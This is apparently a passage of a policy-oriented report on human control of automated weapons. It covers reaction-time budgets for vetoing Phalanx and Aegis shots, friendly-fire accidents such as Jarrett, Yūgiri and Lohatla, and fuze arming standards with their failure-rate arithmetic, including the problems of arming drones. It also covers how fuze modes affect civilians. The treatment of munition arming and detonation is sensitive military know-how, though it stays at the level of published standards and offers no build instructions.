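| First detected at | Time to impact | Time for people, after tracking and before gun range | Compared with the 25 s they need |
|---|---|---|---|
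| 15 km | 50 s | 40 s | 15 s to spare |
| 10.5 km | 35 s | 25 s | Just enough |
| 6 km | 20 s | 10 s | 15 s short |
| 3 km | 10 s | 0 s | 25 s short |

The break-even distance comes from adding the gun's range to the distance that the missile covers while the ship tracks it and people think:

1,500 m + 300 m/s × (5 s + 25 s) = 10,500 m

An operator needs the same 25 seconds to check an object before vetoing a shot as before consenting to one, so a veto based on an actual check also stops being usable at 10.5 km. Inside that distance, a gun that needs consent does not fire and the missile may hit the ship, whereas a gun that fires unless vetoed shoots at something nobody has checked. At 6 km an operator could still veto on a hunch, but at 3 km there is no time even for that, because the object comes within range just as the radar finishes building its track.

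The faster a missile flies, the farther away it must be detected to give people enough time. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, from a US Navy training manual, lists anti-ship missiles that fly at more than twice the speed of sound. If a missile flying at 600 metres a second is first detected at 15 km, people have 17.5 seconds, which is 7.5 seconds less than they need.

Machines take much less time. SIPRI gives 6 seconds from detection to launch for the Rapier, a British air defence missile. A 1996 wire report in The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, gives 2 seconds from detection to firing for the Phalanx on its most sensitive setting.

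Once the gun opens fire, a veto can only cut the burst short. The current Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, so if an operator takes one second to react, it fires 75 rounds in that time. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before somebody corrects it. At worst, a weapon fires until its magazine is empty, which would take the Phalanx about 20 seconds. Scharre describes a steering wheel in a self-driving car at highway speed as "merely the illusion of control" if the driver isn't paying attention. A veto button at 3 km gives no more control than that, even to an attentive operator.

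A crew can recover some time by doing part of the thinking in advance. If the captain knows that no friendly aircraft will fly in a certain sector for the next hour, the 15 seconds for identification shrink to almost nothing. But the captain has then judged a sector and a period of time rather than the object itself, and that judgement is reliable only if the flight schedule is.

### Phalanx and Aegis

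The Phalanx, a 20 mm gun, has two main modes. In manual mode, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the computer finds and evaluates the threat and displays "recommend fire", and the operator then fires. The operator therefore chooses the moment, but only after the computer has classified the target as a threat. In automatic mode the computer also opens fire, and the operator can override it to break off. The US Navy's fact sheet, *MK 15*, adds that the gun assesses whether it has destroyed the target. In automatic mode, the computer therefore controls when the burst ends as well as when it begins, unless the operator intervenes.

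According to NavWeaps, a version of the gun from the late 1980s, when in automatic control, ranked the first six threats it detected at about 9,100 metres and engaged at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the distance between those points in about 18 seconds. An operator who first learned of the missile when the gun ranked it would have had that long to veto the engagement, less than the 25 seconds in the time budget. Other sensors on the ship may warn the operator earlier, which would make the veto usable.

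Keeping the gun in a safer mode can also leave a ship undefended. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, the first from 22.5 nautical miles. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, about a minute after that launch the crew sent the pilot a second radio warning and only then put the Phalanx on standby. The gun could have fired within seconds, but nobody had authorized it to. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

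Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, directs long-range missiles, so it has more time to respond. Crews control its automatic behaviour largely by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes crews inserting doctrine to "adjust and select automated system reactions". Under such a rule, somebody decides in advance that the ship will fire if an object meets certain conditions, and the computer detects when one does.

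The political scientist P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), lists four Aegis modes. In semi-automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special", they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer applies them. In automatic mode, the system works without the operators, although they can see what it is doing. In "casualty" mode, it can do whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. In every mode except semi-automatic, the system can fire without a new human order. According to Work, Aegis and the Army's Patriot can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

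Human control didn't help in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and shot one down. The Navy's investigation, as Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports, found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed missteps by people, rushed training and failed equipment. (Why supervisors misjudge what they see is a question for the section on consent and veto.)

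Crews on many American warships without Aegis have a comparable choice. The Ship Self-Defense System, which links the sensors and weapons on those ships, can stop at a "recommend engage" display or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons, jam an incoming missile and launch decoys by itself.

### Protecting vehicles, and shooting at drones

Active protection systems defend tanks and other vehicles by shooting at incoming rockets and missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to approve or veto the shot. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds. Human reaction time takes about 0.25 seconds, which leaves about 0.15 seconds for the person to understand the threat, choose and act, and for the system to intercept the grenade.

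The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system decides only whether to switch it on. Israel's Trophy, the best-known example, tracks the incoming weapon by radar, calculates whether it will hit the vehicle and fires only if it will. This is the plainest form of standing permission to fire, but it covers only fast objects on a collision course at very short range. The main danger is to soldiers walking beside the vehicle, whom the crew has to consider when it switches the system on because it can't do so once a rocket is coming.

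Drones are a different problem because many are slow. A long-range attack drone flying at 50 metres a second and first detected at 15 km takes 270 seconds to come within 1.5 km of a gun. An operator who spends 25 seconds on each drone could check about ten in that time, so there is no need to give up human consent against one such drone. Automatic fire becomes tempting when forty arrive together, or when a small drone appears from behind a building a few hundred metres away.

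Makers of automated gun turrets differ on who decides when to fire. The American company Allen Control Systems builds the Bullfrog, a machine-gun turret that finds, tracks and aims at drones by itself. The company has presented it with a person approving the shot, but says the turret could technically fire without that approval. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret searches, aims and fires with almost no human involvement, according to its backers in 2025. For both guns, then, whether a person takes part in the decision to fire depends on the settings and orders of the unit using them, and an observer couldn't tell by looking at the turret.

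The Phalanx now also targets drones. The US Army adapted it to protect bases from mortar shells and rockets, which made falling bullets a concern. NavWeaps reports that the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, instead of solid tungsten. According to SIPRI, the ship's gun can engage fast boats as well as aircraft and missiles, but the land version engages only incoming projectiles in the air, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to hit bystanders. By limiting the targets, designers narrowed what the crew authorises when it switches the gun on, which helps even when nobody has time to veto a shot.

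### USS *Jarrett* and USS *Missouri*, 1991

On 25 February 1991 the American frigate *Jarrett* was helping to protect the battleship *Missouri* off Kuwait. The *Missouri* fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s Phalanx gun shot at the chaff and hit the battleship behind it. The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* cites an estimate by the *Missouri*'s former executive officer that four rounds struck. One went through thin plating and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt. The ships were two to three miles apart, well beyond the gun's effective range, but a Phalanx bullet can travel about 5,500 metres before it falls into the sea.

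The Department says the gun was in automatic mode and "malfunctioned", but doesn't identify the fault. It places the shooting during the morning's Silkworm attack, when the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot the missile down. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it in the afternoon, during a false alarm. Another British ship had mistaken smoke from an oil well for a missile launch, and the *Missouri*'s chaff drifted between the two American ships. In this version, the *Jarrett*'s gun didn't fire in the morning because the missile never came within range. The afternoon version is more detailed but relies heavily on a history blog. The official ship history describes the morning attack at length but doesn't mention the shooting.

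On either account, the crew's only act was to enable automatic mode. The computer picked the target and opened fire, and neither account mentions anyone stopping the short burst. The published accounts don't settle whether the gun malfunctioned. Chaff is made to look like a target on radar, so a gun that fires at it could be working as designed. But a drifting cloud shouldn't pass a test based on speed and direction, which suggests a fault. In either case, the permission to fire evidently covered the direction in which the *Missouri* lay, and a crew can know that before any alarm.

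### The Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri*, 1996

In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft towed a target past the *Yūgiri* so that the ship's crew could practise with its Phalanx gun. The gun shot down the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yūgiri*'s crew rescued them.

Suspicion fell on the gun at first. Japanese defence officials told reporters that the American-made weapon was supposed to have programming that prevented it from shooting the towing aircraft. But in October a Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the ship had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The investigation also faulted the captain for failing to catch the mistake.

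The order to fire may have come less than half a minute too early. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, about 175 metres a second. American officials said the target trailed about 2.5 miles behind, so it would have passed any given point about 23 seconds after the aircraft. An order timed correctly for the target could therefore still have endangered the aircraft. But a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which is about half a second of flight. If so, nobody could have reliably timed the order to hit the target and spare the aircraft, and much of the blame would shift to whoever planned the exercise. The American figure seems more plausible, because it would not be sensible to tow a target for live gunfire 100 metres behind an aircraft carrying two people.

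A person started the firing, and the gun kept shooting at whatever it was tracking, at 50 rounds a second. News reports of the investigation don't specify which mode the gun was in, so the officer may have approved a shot at an aircraft the gun had already picked out, or released the gun to find its own target. Either way, the gun fired at a different object from the one the officer intended.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, 2007

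On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun, a computerised Oerlikon with two 35 mm barrels, killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the Lohatla training ground. The evidence is poor for early claims that a "robot cannon" or a software fault was responsible.

*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north, on the first day that these soldiers used live ammunition. Technicians had just repaired one of the guns. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that when this gun fired afterwards, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left and it fired eight shells in two seconds. The swing would have pointed it along the line of guns.

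The defence minister had told parliament that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. The gun usually fires about 18 shells a second from its two barrels combined, so eight shells should take a little under half a second. Neither the minister's figure nor the two seconds fits that rate, though perhaps the two seconds include the gun's swing. An early newspaper story said the gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life to stop it. If the gun fired only eight shells, almost no one could have had time to try to stop it.

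A military board of inquiry and the police both blamed a mechanical failure. The board found a break in the connection between a selector lever for the hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the mount. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, adds that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a pin failure in another country. A week after the accident, Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at Jane's, had suggested a different mechanical cause, that a jammed shell might have set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning (Engadget, *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*, 2007). The board's account deserves more weight because the board had examined the guns and O'Halloran had not.

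The board's finding explains why the gun turned, but the published summaries don't say why it kept firing as it turned. Most likely, the command to fire was still in force. If so, a person started the gun firing in one direction and it kept firing as it turned to another, without a computer choosing a target at any point.

Blame is still disputed. The board ruled out human negligence, but Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been some. The information he had seen suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, barriers that keep the mount from turning outside its permitted arc. Young said they would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. End-stops are a simple interlock that, unlike a veto, doesn't depend on anyone reacting within half a second.

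## Arming: how a munition becomes able to explode

The end-stops that were apparently missing at Lohatla are an example of an interlock, a device or rule that blocks an action until a separate condition is met. Arming safety relies almost entirely on interlocks. A missile may spend twenty years in depots, trucks and ships' magazines, close to the people it is meant to protect, and less than a minute in flight. During those years somebody will probably drop it, and it may be exposed to fire, lightning or a wiring fault. The safety and arming device must keep the warhead from exploding in any of these events, yet allow it to arm within seconds of launch.

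Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off unintentionally, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a DEVCOM Armaments Center slide presentation by the US Army engineer Stephen Redington. Fuzes of the Second World War were the first required to sense two independent signs of launch. Redington writes that most fuze safety rules "have been paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians".

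Engineers also define "armed" strictly. Lalbahadur (2018) quotes the current American definition in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*. Under that definition, a munition with one of the two main types of fuze counts as armed as soon as its safeguard would fail to stop an explosion 0.5 per cent of the time.

### What the published standards require

The main American standard for fuzes is MIL-STD-1316. Its current version, revision F, dates from August 2017, and a Department of Defense notice, *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2023), confirmed that it is still valid. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026) reports that work on revision G has started and that NATO issued the current version of its own fuze standard, STANAG 4187, in June 2022. The two standards are similar partly because the American working group that maintains MIL-STD-1316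 also helps lead the NATO team responsible for STANAG 4187.

Many free copies online, including the one Integrated Publishing hosts, are of the older revision E. Revision E requires at least two independent safety features, each of which must prevent accidental arming. A different physical condition must release each feature, and at least one of those conditions must occur after the munition starts to move. Only an intentional launch may start the arming process, and a delay must then give the munition time to reach a safe distance. It must be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

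The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* also sets maximum failure rates. Redington's slides, which cite revision F, give the same numbers.

| Period | Arming too early | Exploding too early |
|---|---|---|
| From the factory until someone intentionally starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until the munition leaves its barrel or launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
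| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The first row covers years of handling, while the other two cover only moments. The limit on early arming is looser after launch, presumably because the munition is moving away and still needs a signal to explode. The limit on explosions stays at one in a million inside the barrel, where an explosion could kill the crew.

These are rates per fuze, so the expected number of failures grows with the stockpile. Army Recognition reports that the Pentagon wants more than 200,000 lethal drones by 2027. If 200,000 fuzes only just met the standard, the expected number of failures before anyone started the arming sequence would be 0.2, or one for every five purchases of that size, while up to 200 fuzes could arm before safe separation.

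Safe separation is the distance from the launcher beyond which a detonation no longer endangers those who fired. The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board, a panel of experts, checks fuze designs before the Army fields them. The board sets this distance at the point where a member of the launch crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment that has an even chance of breaking bare skin, according to *An Overview of the U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board* by Chris Janow, who chaired the board.

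The safe separation distance depends on how the warhead throws its fragments, while the arming distance depends on the fuze. Lalbahadur compares them to the required and actual gaps between cars. If safety authorities decide that cars at 50 miles an hour need a gap of five car lengths, then 5.1 lengths is enough and three is not. A fuze that arms too soon is like a gap of three lengths, which does no harm by itself but leaves too little room if something goes wrong.

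A rocket motor can kill people even if the warhead never arms, so motors have their own standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1901A*. It requires designers to keep the ignition system from arming until there is a valid launch or a confirmed intention to launch, and to delay arming as long as operations allow. The limit before intentional arming is again one failure in a million, according to the copy hosted by Integrated Publishing.

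The fire on the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal* in July 1967 shows why both standards are necessary. An electrical surge launched a rocket from a parked aircraft across the deck and into another aircraft's fuel tank. To save time, crews had been completing one safety step earlier than the rules allowed, and a second safeguard was not in place. The rocket's warhead had not armed, so it did not detonate, but the burning fuel set off bombs on the deck and 134 people died.

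### The arithmetic of independence

Nobody can prove a rate of one in a million by trying out fuzes. Testers would need about three million trials without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident of it. Engineers instead combine features whose failure rates they can estimate. Suppose that each of two features fails once in 1,000:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent, like two people tossing separate coins. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each feature's failures come from something that disables both, such as heat, corrosion or a mistake on the assembly line:

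failures from a shared cause = 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 10 in a million

failures from separate causes = (0.99 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1 in a million

total ≈ 11 in a million

The design now fails eleven times as often as the standard allows, and almost all of the excess comes from the 1 per cent.

| Share of each feature's failures that disable both | Joint failures per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2 |
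| 1 per cent | 11 |
| 10 per cent | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

More reliable parts help less when both features can fail from a shared cause. Cutting each feature's failure rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, would reduce the joint rate a hundredfold if the failures were fully independent. If 1 per cent of failures were shared, the joint rate would fall only about elevenfold, to roughly one in a million. A third feature of the same kind would not protect against a cause that disables all three. Reviewers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes, even rare ones.

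Revision F added a definition of common-cause failure, in which one fault or event defeats several safeguards at once. The passage from revision E quoted by Integrated Publishing refers only to common-mode failure. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) defines that as several parts failing in the same way, whatever the cause. If one part cracks in the cold and another cracks from being dropped, they fail in the same mode but from separate causes, so their failure probabilities can still be multiplied. Multiplying them is wrong if a single fire melts one part and jams the other, even though the modes differ.

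Under Janow's test, two features are independent only if the failure "or subversion" of one does not affect the other. They must also sense different things. Speed and acceleration do not count as different, because any push that produces one also produces the other.

Redington is skeptical of very small probabilities. He writes that an analysis that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point, and he wants conservative estimates based on the design, without credit for a good inspection record. Some of his examples from forty years of work involve causes that no analyst would have thought to include. In one, certified components failed because someone had marked them with the word "pass".

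The treatment of software is harsher still. Under the Army board's guidance, as the DEVCOM Armaments Center presents it, analysts give software and microprocessors a failure probability of about 100 per cent. With two other features that each fail once in 1,000, the sum becomes:

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

So a design may include software, but the rest of it must meet the limit as if the software had already failed. This is an accounting rule and doesn't measure how often software fails. It saves analysts from tracing every path through a complicated program, which they might get wrong. It also means that a software company gets no credit in the calculation for improving its product.

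### Why the fuze has to sense the launch for itself

Fuze reviewers use "environment" for a physical condition that a launch produces, such as strong, sustained acceleration. An "event" is something that happens in the munition, or a signal that reports it. Janow's overview of the review board lists several events, including a launch cable disconnecting, fins unfolding, the munition reaching the top of its path, and a signal that guidance is working. The board wants safety features to respond to environments wherever possible.

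An event can happen without a launch. A cable can come loose in a hangar, and a faulty computer can send a launch signal to a missile that is still on its rack. The acceleration of a missile leaving its launcher is much harder to reproduce by accident. Revision E adds that designers should avoid using conditions that a fuze may meet at the same strength before launch. Otherwise, jolts from a rough road could release a safety feature while the fuze is being carried in a truck.

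The distinction has exceptions. Revision E counts the act of launching as an environment if the resulting signal irreversibly commits the munition to completing the launch. Janow accepts that a second environment is sometimes very hard to sense. Designers may then use an event, but they should tie it to a condition, such as a period in which it must occur.

Lalbahadur's quiz describes a missile whose guidance computer, after the launch signal, confirms to the fuze that it has measured the expected acceleration. The quiz states that this is not a valid arming environment and asks why. One possible answer is that the fuze has not sensed the acceleration directly, which is also the objection in Janow's guidelines. Janow would let measurements pass through the guidance computer to the fuze, provided that the computer doesn't alter them and the fuze's own logic interprets them, but he would still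 prefer the fuze to have its own sensors.

Part of his reason is cost. Once the guidance computer interprets launch data for the fuze, it becomes critical to safety, and certifying it is expensive and cumbersome. Another reason is that one fault in the computer can produce several false reports. Suppose an error makes it start its flight program while the missile is still on the rack. It may then report a launch, a good course and a target ahead, and a fuze that relied on those reports would appear to have three confirmations. A fuze with its own accelerometer would register no launch, and the warhead would stay safe.

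Revision F made this a general rule. The draft that Janow presented in 2012 required designers to isolate the control of safety features from the munition's other processes and to use the logic that controls arming for nothing else. Lalbahadur likewise wrote in *US and NATO Fuzing Related Standards* that, under the coming revision, the control of safety logic "must be dedicated and isolated".

The Pentagon's definitions of autonomy contain no such rule. The fuze standard is the clearest existing barrier to giving one piece of software control of aiming, firing, arming and detonation, but it isn't an absolute ban. Where isolation was technically impossible, the 2012 draft let designers explain why to the reviewers, but every component they had not isolated, including software, then counted as part of the fuze and had to meet the fuze standard.

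The rules for programmable electronics in safety features would be hard for image-recognition software to meet. Hughes (2011) sets them out in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, and the Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012) kept them unchanged. Designers must use the simplest device that can practically do the job, and it must not be reprogrammable. They must disclose, document and assess every function it contains, because an undocumented one could defeat the safety feature. If all the safety features use logic devices, at least two must use dissimilar kinds, kept physically and functionally separate. Hughes warns that engineers can still build any logic device into a fuze unsafely.

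A neural network trained on thousands of images could hardly pass review, because it is far from the simplest device and its developers can't list everything it will do. Review boards also expect to know in detail how a fuze works, so a supplier can't keep its method secret from them.

Meanwhile, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a memo from the defence secretary, calls for drone software that units can update within hours and for models retrained every night. Engineers can follow both policies only if the arming logic doesn't depend on the software that recognises targets. If it did, each retraining would invalidate the previous day's safety analysis.

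But the rule has a limited purpose. A fuze can sense that a missile has left its launcher, but not whether anyone meant to launch it at that target. The Patriot missiles that hit allied aircraft in 2003 had been launched, so even perfect arming features would have let them arm. The failure rates in Revision E cover only the period up to safe separation, or until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection", and do not account for civilians near the target.

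### Drones that take off gently

An artillery shell's fuze can easily detect firing, because almost nothing else that happens to a shell resembles being fired from a gun. Launch is harder to detect on a small quadcopter, which rises about as fast as a passenger lift. The forces on its warhead during takeoff may be weaker than those in the truck that delivered it, and carrying it up a flight of stairs also raises it. Designers therefore have more difficulty finding two physical conditions that the drone meets only in flight.

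The exception for an irreversible launch signal helps little here. A pilot can land a quadcopter a minute after take-off, so the take-off does not commit anyone to an attack. Janow's concession on events may be more useful, but it weakens the protection because the fuze then relies partly on information from the drone itself.

Distance is a problem too. A shell that has been in the air for two seconds is two seconds' flight away from the gun. Suppose that a drone's warhead may arm ten seconds after take-off, on the assumption that it flies away at 15 metres a second:

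expected distance = 15 m/s × 10 s = 150 m

If the pilot hovers for eight of those seconds to check the camera, the drone has gone only 30 metres. If it circles, it may be directly above the people who launched it. Revision E requires an arming delay that ensures safe separation under "all defined operational conditions". For a drone, those include hovering, turning back and drifting with the wind, so a fixed time alone can't meet the requirement.

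DefenseScoop (2026) lists the number of drone models among the reasons drones are difficult to fuze. Each model may take off, climb and shake differently, so evidence that a fuze can recognise one drone's flight may not apply to the next. According to the U.S. Army's *Lethal unmanned aerial systems*, the Army's weapons engineers are developing a safety and arming device for drones that complies with MIL-STD-1316, which suggests they think such a device can meet the standard.

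### Munitions that wait, and munitions that come back

The arming delay protects the people around the launcher at the time of launch. A Harpy may circle for hours, and a mine can lie in place for much longer. By then friendly troops may have moved into the area, and distance from the original launcher is no longer a good measure of their safety.

One remedy is to arm later, perhaps only when a loitering munition begins its attack. The fuze would then need a reliable sign that the attack has begun. Motion is a poor one, because a dive on a target can closely resemble a dive to avoid a hill. The other options are an operator's command, which jamming may block, and a signal from the guidance software, which reviewers distrust.

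A sensible compromise would be to keep the launch conditions and also require the later signal. Software could then keep a munition from arming even after it had met the physical tests, but could not arm one that had failed them. If the software gave the signal too soon, the munition would be no more dangerous than one that arms after an ordinary launch delay. This fits the accounting rule that treats software as already failed.

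Recovery is harder, because it brings the munition back to people. A loitering munition may find no target, or its operator may abort the attack and fly it home. Somebody then has to re-safe the armed munition, or return it to a state in which it cannot detonate, before a soldier picks it up. If re-safing failed once in 1,000 times and a unit recovered 20 drones a day, the unit would pick up a live one every 50 days on average. By comparison, the standard allows a munition close to friendly troops before launch to be armed no more than once in a million times.

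By the same reasoning as for launch, a single fault should not be able to leave the munition armed and also report it as safe. Confirmation that the munition has been re-safed adds very little if it comes from the computer that carried out the order. The fuze should also have to sense a new launch before it can arm again. Otherwise the evidence from the first flight would still count towards arming while the drone was in a soldier's rucksack.

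Standards writers had faced parts of this problem before armed quadcopters became common. Janow's 2012 draft defined "de-armed" and "sterilized", the term for a fuze that can never work again, and added requirements for recovering mines and laying them again. By 2015 Lalbahadur had listed a document in preparation on networked munitions that operators could switch on and off by radio. Ostar-Exel and Picinic now list new guidelines, JOTP-057, for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones that troops can recover safely. NATO's counterpart, STANAG 4809, was due for ratification in September 2026.

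A farmer or a bomb disposal team may find a munition that crashed on the way home, and its fuze may still hold firing energy. Revision E set a 30-minute limit for draining that energy from an electrically fired fuze. The 2012 draft of revision F replaced this with a time "as short as practical" after the fuze fails or reaches the end of its working life. The change gives designers of long-endurance weapons more freedom, but it leaves anyone who finds the munition without a standard time to wait.

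### Warheads put together at the front

Both armies in Ukraine attach munitions to cheap drones, often in workshops near the front and sometimes using munitions made for another weapon. Certification to a fuze standard can't show that the resulting weapon is safe or reliable. A fuze certified for a gun arms only when fired from one, which never happens on a drone. Either the munition won't arm, or someone has modified it and its original failure rate no longer applies. The soldiers who build, carry and launch the drone are the most exposed to any change in that rate.

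Janow's board certifies a fuze only in a specific configuration and for a specific use. He complains that some contractors and Pentagon staff had told potential customers that an approved design would automatically be approved elsewhere, and stresses that this is not necessarily true. Front-line assembly depends on that assumption, because soldiers want to move a warhead from one drone to another as the mission changes.

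American policy now encourages that. The Department of Defense memo of July 2025 calls for troops to assemble drones from commercial parts with swappable payloads, and gives weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. The process Janow described in 2011 was built around quarterly reviews. A board can meet the new deadline by refusing a request, and the memo calls for safe weaponisation as well as speed. But it also states that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", while fuze engineers usually stress caution.

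The memo also exempts small drones, with few exceptions, from the requirements for materiel release, the formal decision that equipment is ready for troops. In the Army's process, final fuze certification comes just before that decision. The exemption may apply only to the aircraft, and the 30-day order implies that boards will still examine what it carries. But a unit could read the memo as allowing it to skip the fuze review.

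Engineers have responded by building arming safety into the payload, so that it stays with the warhead from drone to drone. According to Army Recognition, a Pentagon prize competition defined a lethal payload as a warhead, its safety and arming device, and the connection to the drone. Soldiers who plug in such a payload do not need to improvise a fuze. This design also fits the isolation rule, because the drone's flight computer and the arming logic start as separate units.

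The U.S. Army's *Drone Dominance 'R' Us* describes a common arming unit that recognises which warhead a soldier has fitted and adjusts its safety and firing parameters to suit. A large warhead throws dangerous fragments farther than a small one, so a unit that misidentified a large warhead as a small one could allow arming too close to the crew. Warhead recognition is therefore part of the safety case, and reviewers would want to know what the unit does when it cannot clearly identify the warhead.

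Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that people are still discussing how to meet the demand for modular payloads that fit any drone. Their slides distinguish mandatory fuze safety requirements from drone guidance that applies only where relevant. DefenseScoop quotes a call for "some type of common standard" to let soldiers mount munitions safely, so at least some of the people involved don't think the existing documents are enough.

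A refusal by the Army's fuze board does not necessarily stop a weapon either. Janow calls the board a gatekeeper, but his chart of the process includes a step where the official in charge of the programme decides whether to proceed without a certificate. He writes that this official, the programme manager and the project team are ultimately responsible for safety. When a drone is assembled at the front, it may not be clear who holds these roles.

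## Detonation: what a fuze decides after arming

Once a munition has armed, the remaining decision is when it explodes. The fuze's rule for deciding this can matter as much to bystanders as where the munition is aimed.

Most fuzes detonate the munition on contact, a fraction of a second after contact, at a set time after firing, or when a sensor detects an object nearby. Many modern artillery fuzes offer several of these modes, and the crew selects one for each shot. The table compares the modes for a shell fired at an occupied building.

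| Mode | When the shell explodes | Who settles it | Who is in most danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | As it hits the wall or roof | Crew select the mode | People on both sides of the wall |
| Delay | Just after it has gone through | Crew select the mode; designers usually fix the delay | People inside |
| Set time | After a given number of seconds in flight | Crew or a computer, for each shot | People in the open below the burst |
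| Nearness | When it senses the building or the ground | Crew select the mode; designers usually fix the distance | People in the open below the burst |

### Setting the fuze at the moment of firing

A mid-century anti-aircraft crew had to set a time fuze before loading the shell, so the setting was already a few seconds old when the gun fired. Some modern guns send the time to the shell electronically as it is loaded or as it leaves the barrel. The fire control computer already has the distance to the target and the speed of the shell, because it needs both to aim, so it can work out the burst time as well. Small timing errors matter a good deal. For a shell flying at 400 metres a second:

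error in burst position = speed × timing error = 400 m/s × 0.01 s = 4 m

A timing error of a tenth of a second would shift the burst by 40 metres, which could move it from a trench to the house behind.

However, the burst can be no more accurate than the measured distance. If a gunner wants an airburst over a trench but the laser rangefinder measures the distance to a hedge 40 metres in front of it, the computer will time the burst for the hedge, where somebody may be sheltering.

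In this example the gunner still chose an airburst, and the computer only calculated the time. Software could choose the mode too, using a rule such as airburst for people in the open and delay for buildings. The mode would then depend on the software's label for the target, so a wrong label would lead to the wrong kind of explosion as well as an attack on the wrong thing.

### Who is near the burst

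The fuze setting is relevant to two rules of the law of armed conflict. Attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose the means and methods of an attack, to limit harm to civilians. They also must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

If a machine gun is firing from the top floor of a house while a family shelters in the basement and people queue for water in the street, the choice of fuze mode affects which group is at greater risk. With a delay, the walls would stop many of the fragments from reaching the queue, but the explosion might bring the floors down on the family. An airburst would probably spare the basement and hit the queue. An officer who knows about both groups may call off the attack or ask for a different weapon. A computer that selects a delay because the target is a building makes that choice without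 information about either group. The legal duty still falls on the officer, who can meet it only if they know which mode the computer will select and can change it.

Automatic fuze setting can also reduce harm to people. One well-timed shell may replace several badly timed ones, and a shell that misses a drone over a town does less harm if it bursts in the air than if it explodes in the street.

Designers sometimes leave the user no choice of burst. KSL's *New US missile appears to have left wide path of death*, an Associated Press story from August 2026, describes three missiles that exploded above a sports complex and two residential neighbourhoods in Lamerd, Iran, on 28 February. Iranian officials said the blasts killed at least 21 civilians, seven of them children. Six weapons experts identified the missiles as the American Precision Strike Missile, which bursts in mid-air and throws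 out tens of thousands of tungsten pellets. US Central Command denies attacking Lamerd and suggested that one of the missiles was an Iranian cruise missile. The denial looks weak, because the experts say the missile in the footage lacks the Iranian model's rounded engine, and the pockmarks across the neighbourhoods fit a pellet burst.

The monitoring group Airwars found deaths up to 50 metres from the bursts and damage more than 150 metres away. A 50-metre radius covers about 7,900 square metres, slightly more than a football pitch, and a 150-metre radius covers nine times that area. The missile's makers advertise its accuracy, but accuracy describes where the burst is centred, not how far the damage spreads. If the designers fixed the burst pattern, the people who fired the missile could protect those neighbourhoods only by not using it there.

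### Munitions that search before they explode

Sensor-fuzed munitions follow a stricter rule and explode only when their sensors detect something that resembles a target. The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, both in service since 2000, are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over the target area. Each submunition scans a patch of ground as it falls. If it detects something that matches an armoured vehicle, it explodes and drives a slug of metal through the vehicle's thin roof.

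The CBU-97 is the American air-dropped equivalent, and the CBU-105 is the same weapon with a guidance kit. Each carries ten canisters with four warheads apiece, for a total of 40.

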